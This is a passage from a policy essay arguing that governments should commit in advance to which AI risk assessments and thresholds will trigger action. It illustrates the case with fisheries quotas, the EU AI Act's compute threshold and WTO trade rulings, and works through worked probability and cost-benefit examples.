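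Governments have less room to pick the finding they prefer if they must name the panel they will rely on before seeing any results. Suppose five independent panels each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A government that can choose after seeing all five results has a 41% chance of having a mistaken all-clear to cite. Naming one panel beforehand reduces that chance to 10%.

Fisheries offer a precedent. In 2008 the governments that manage Atlantic bluefin tuna set an eastern catch limit of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, although their scientists had advised 15,000 or less. In 2022 they adopted a procedure in which a formula calculates the catch limit from data on the tuna stocks. They can still argue about the formula, but they have to do so before they know what limit it will give them.

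The AI Act contains a simple trigger of this kind. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and extra duties follow. The number is easy to check and hard to dispute afterwards, but it measures the computation used in training rather than how dangerous the model is.

A trigger based on danger might require the government to block the release of a model's weights for six months while testers examine the safeguards. The block would apply if a joint test by at least three national institutes found that the model raised novices' success at a stand-in biological task by 10 percentage points or more, and chance was an unlikely explanation. These figures are only an example, and experts would need to choose the task for a real proposal.

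With two assessments, the government would also have to decide whether one warning is enough. Suppose each panel, again independently, flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Real dangers caught | False alarms on safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either panel warns | 99% | 19% |
| Act only if both warn | 81% | 1% |

A cautious government would choose the first rule and one that fears losing useful models the second. Both choices are defensible. Switching between the rules after the panels have reported would not be. (The real AI panels share sources and people, so the two rules would probably differ less than this.)

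Courts can enforce a commitment written into law, but one a minister makes in a speech depends on somebody remembering it. In either case, the government can set the threshold so high that no model will ever reach it, cut the testers' budget, or deny them access to new models.

A trigger can also put pressure on the scientists, as the prospect of a treaty did in the acid rain groups. If a ban depended on whether a panel wrote "serious risk", every member would know the consequence of using those words. Tying the trigger to a measured result would help. An escape clause would also help, because AI tests go out of date quickly. It would let the government depart from its commitment if it published its reasons and won a vote in parliament.

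### When governments weigh risks differently

One objection to these restraints is that elected governments are supposed to make their own choices. Scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority on how much of it a country should accept. Guterres made a similar point in New Delhi, saying that "science informs, but humans decide", according to Common Dreams.

The objection is correct, and trade law already allows for it. Under the WTO agreement, each government sets its own level of protection, however strict, and reviewers examine only the science behind the rule and whether the government treats similar risks consistently. In the *Hormones* case, the Appellate Body found it arbitrary that Europe banned growth hormones in cattle while letting farmers give pigs two growth promoters that also raised concerns about cancer. Europe had to explain the difference, though the Appellate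 Body did not consider it disguised protectionism.

Two governments can accept the same assessment and reach opposite decisions without using it selectively, because the benefits they weigh against the risk may differ. In a hypothetical case, both accept a panel's estimate that releasing a certain open-weight model has a 5% chance of leading to an attack that costs $20 billion, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. In country A, the model would bring $3 billion of benefits to hospitals and farms, so A allows the release. In country B, the benefits would be only $0.5 billion, so B forbids it.

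Suppose A instead announces that the chance is 0.5%, citing a panel whose estimate suits its policy better. A gains nothing, because the policy already made sense at 5%, and its citizens can no longer see what the decision depended on. If A had been open about its reasons, they could have worked out that the release stops being worthwhile when the chance of an attack passes 15% (3 ÷ 20). B's threshold is 2.5%. Each government could publish its threshold before the next assessment comes out.

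American officials could defend their position in the same way, by accepting the Safety Report's findings and arguing that falling behind in a strategic competition would be worse than the dangers the report describes. Many people would disagree, but the dispute would be about priorities, and voters could judge it.

The argument from national choice is weaker when other countries share the danger. Anyone in B can download a model that A has released, and an attack using it might happen in B. A is entitled to decide how much risk its own citizens should run, but not how much B's should. B would have good reason to ask which assessment A relied on and whether its reasoning would hold up against the four questions from the 2008 ruling.
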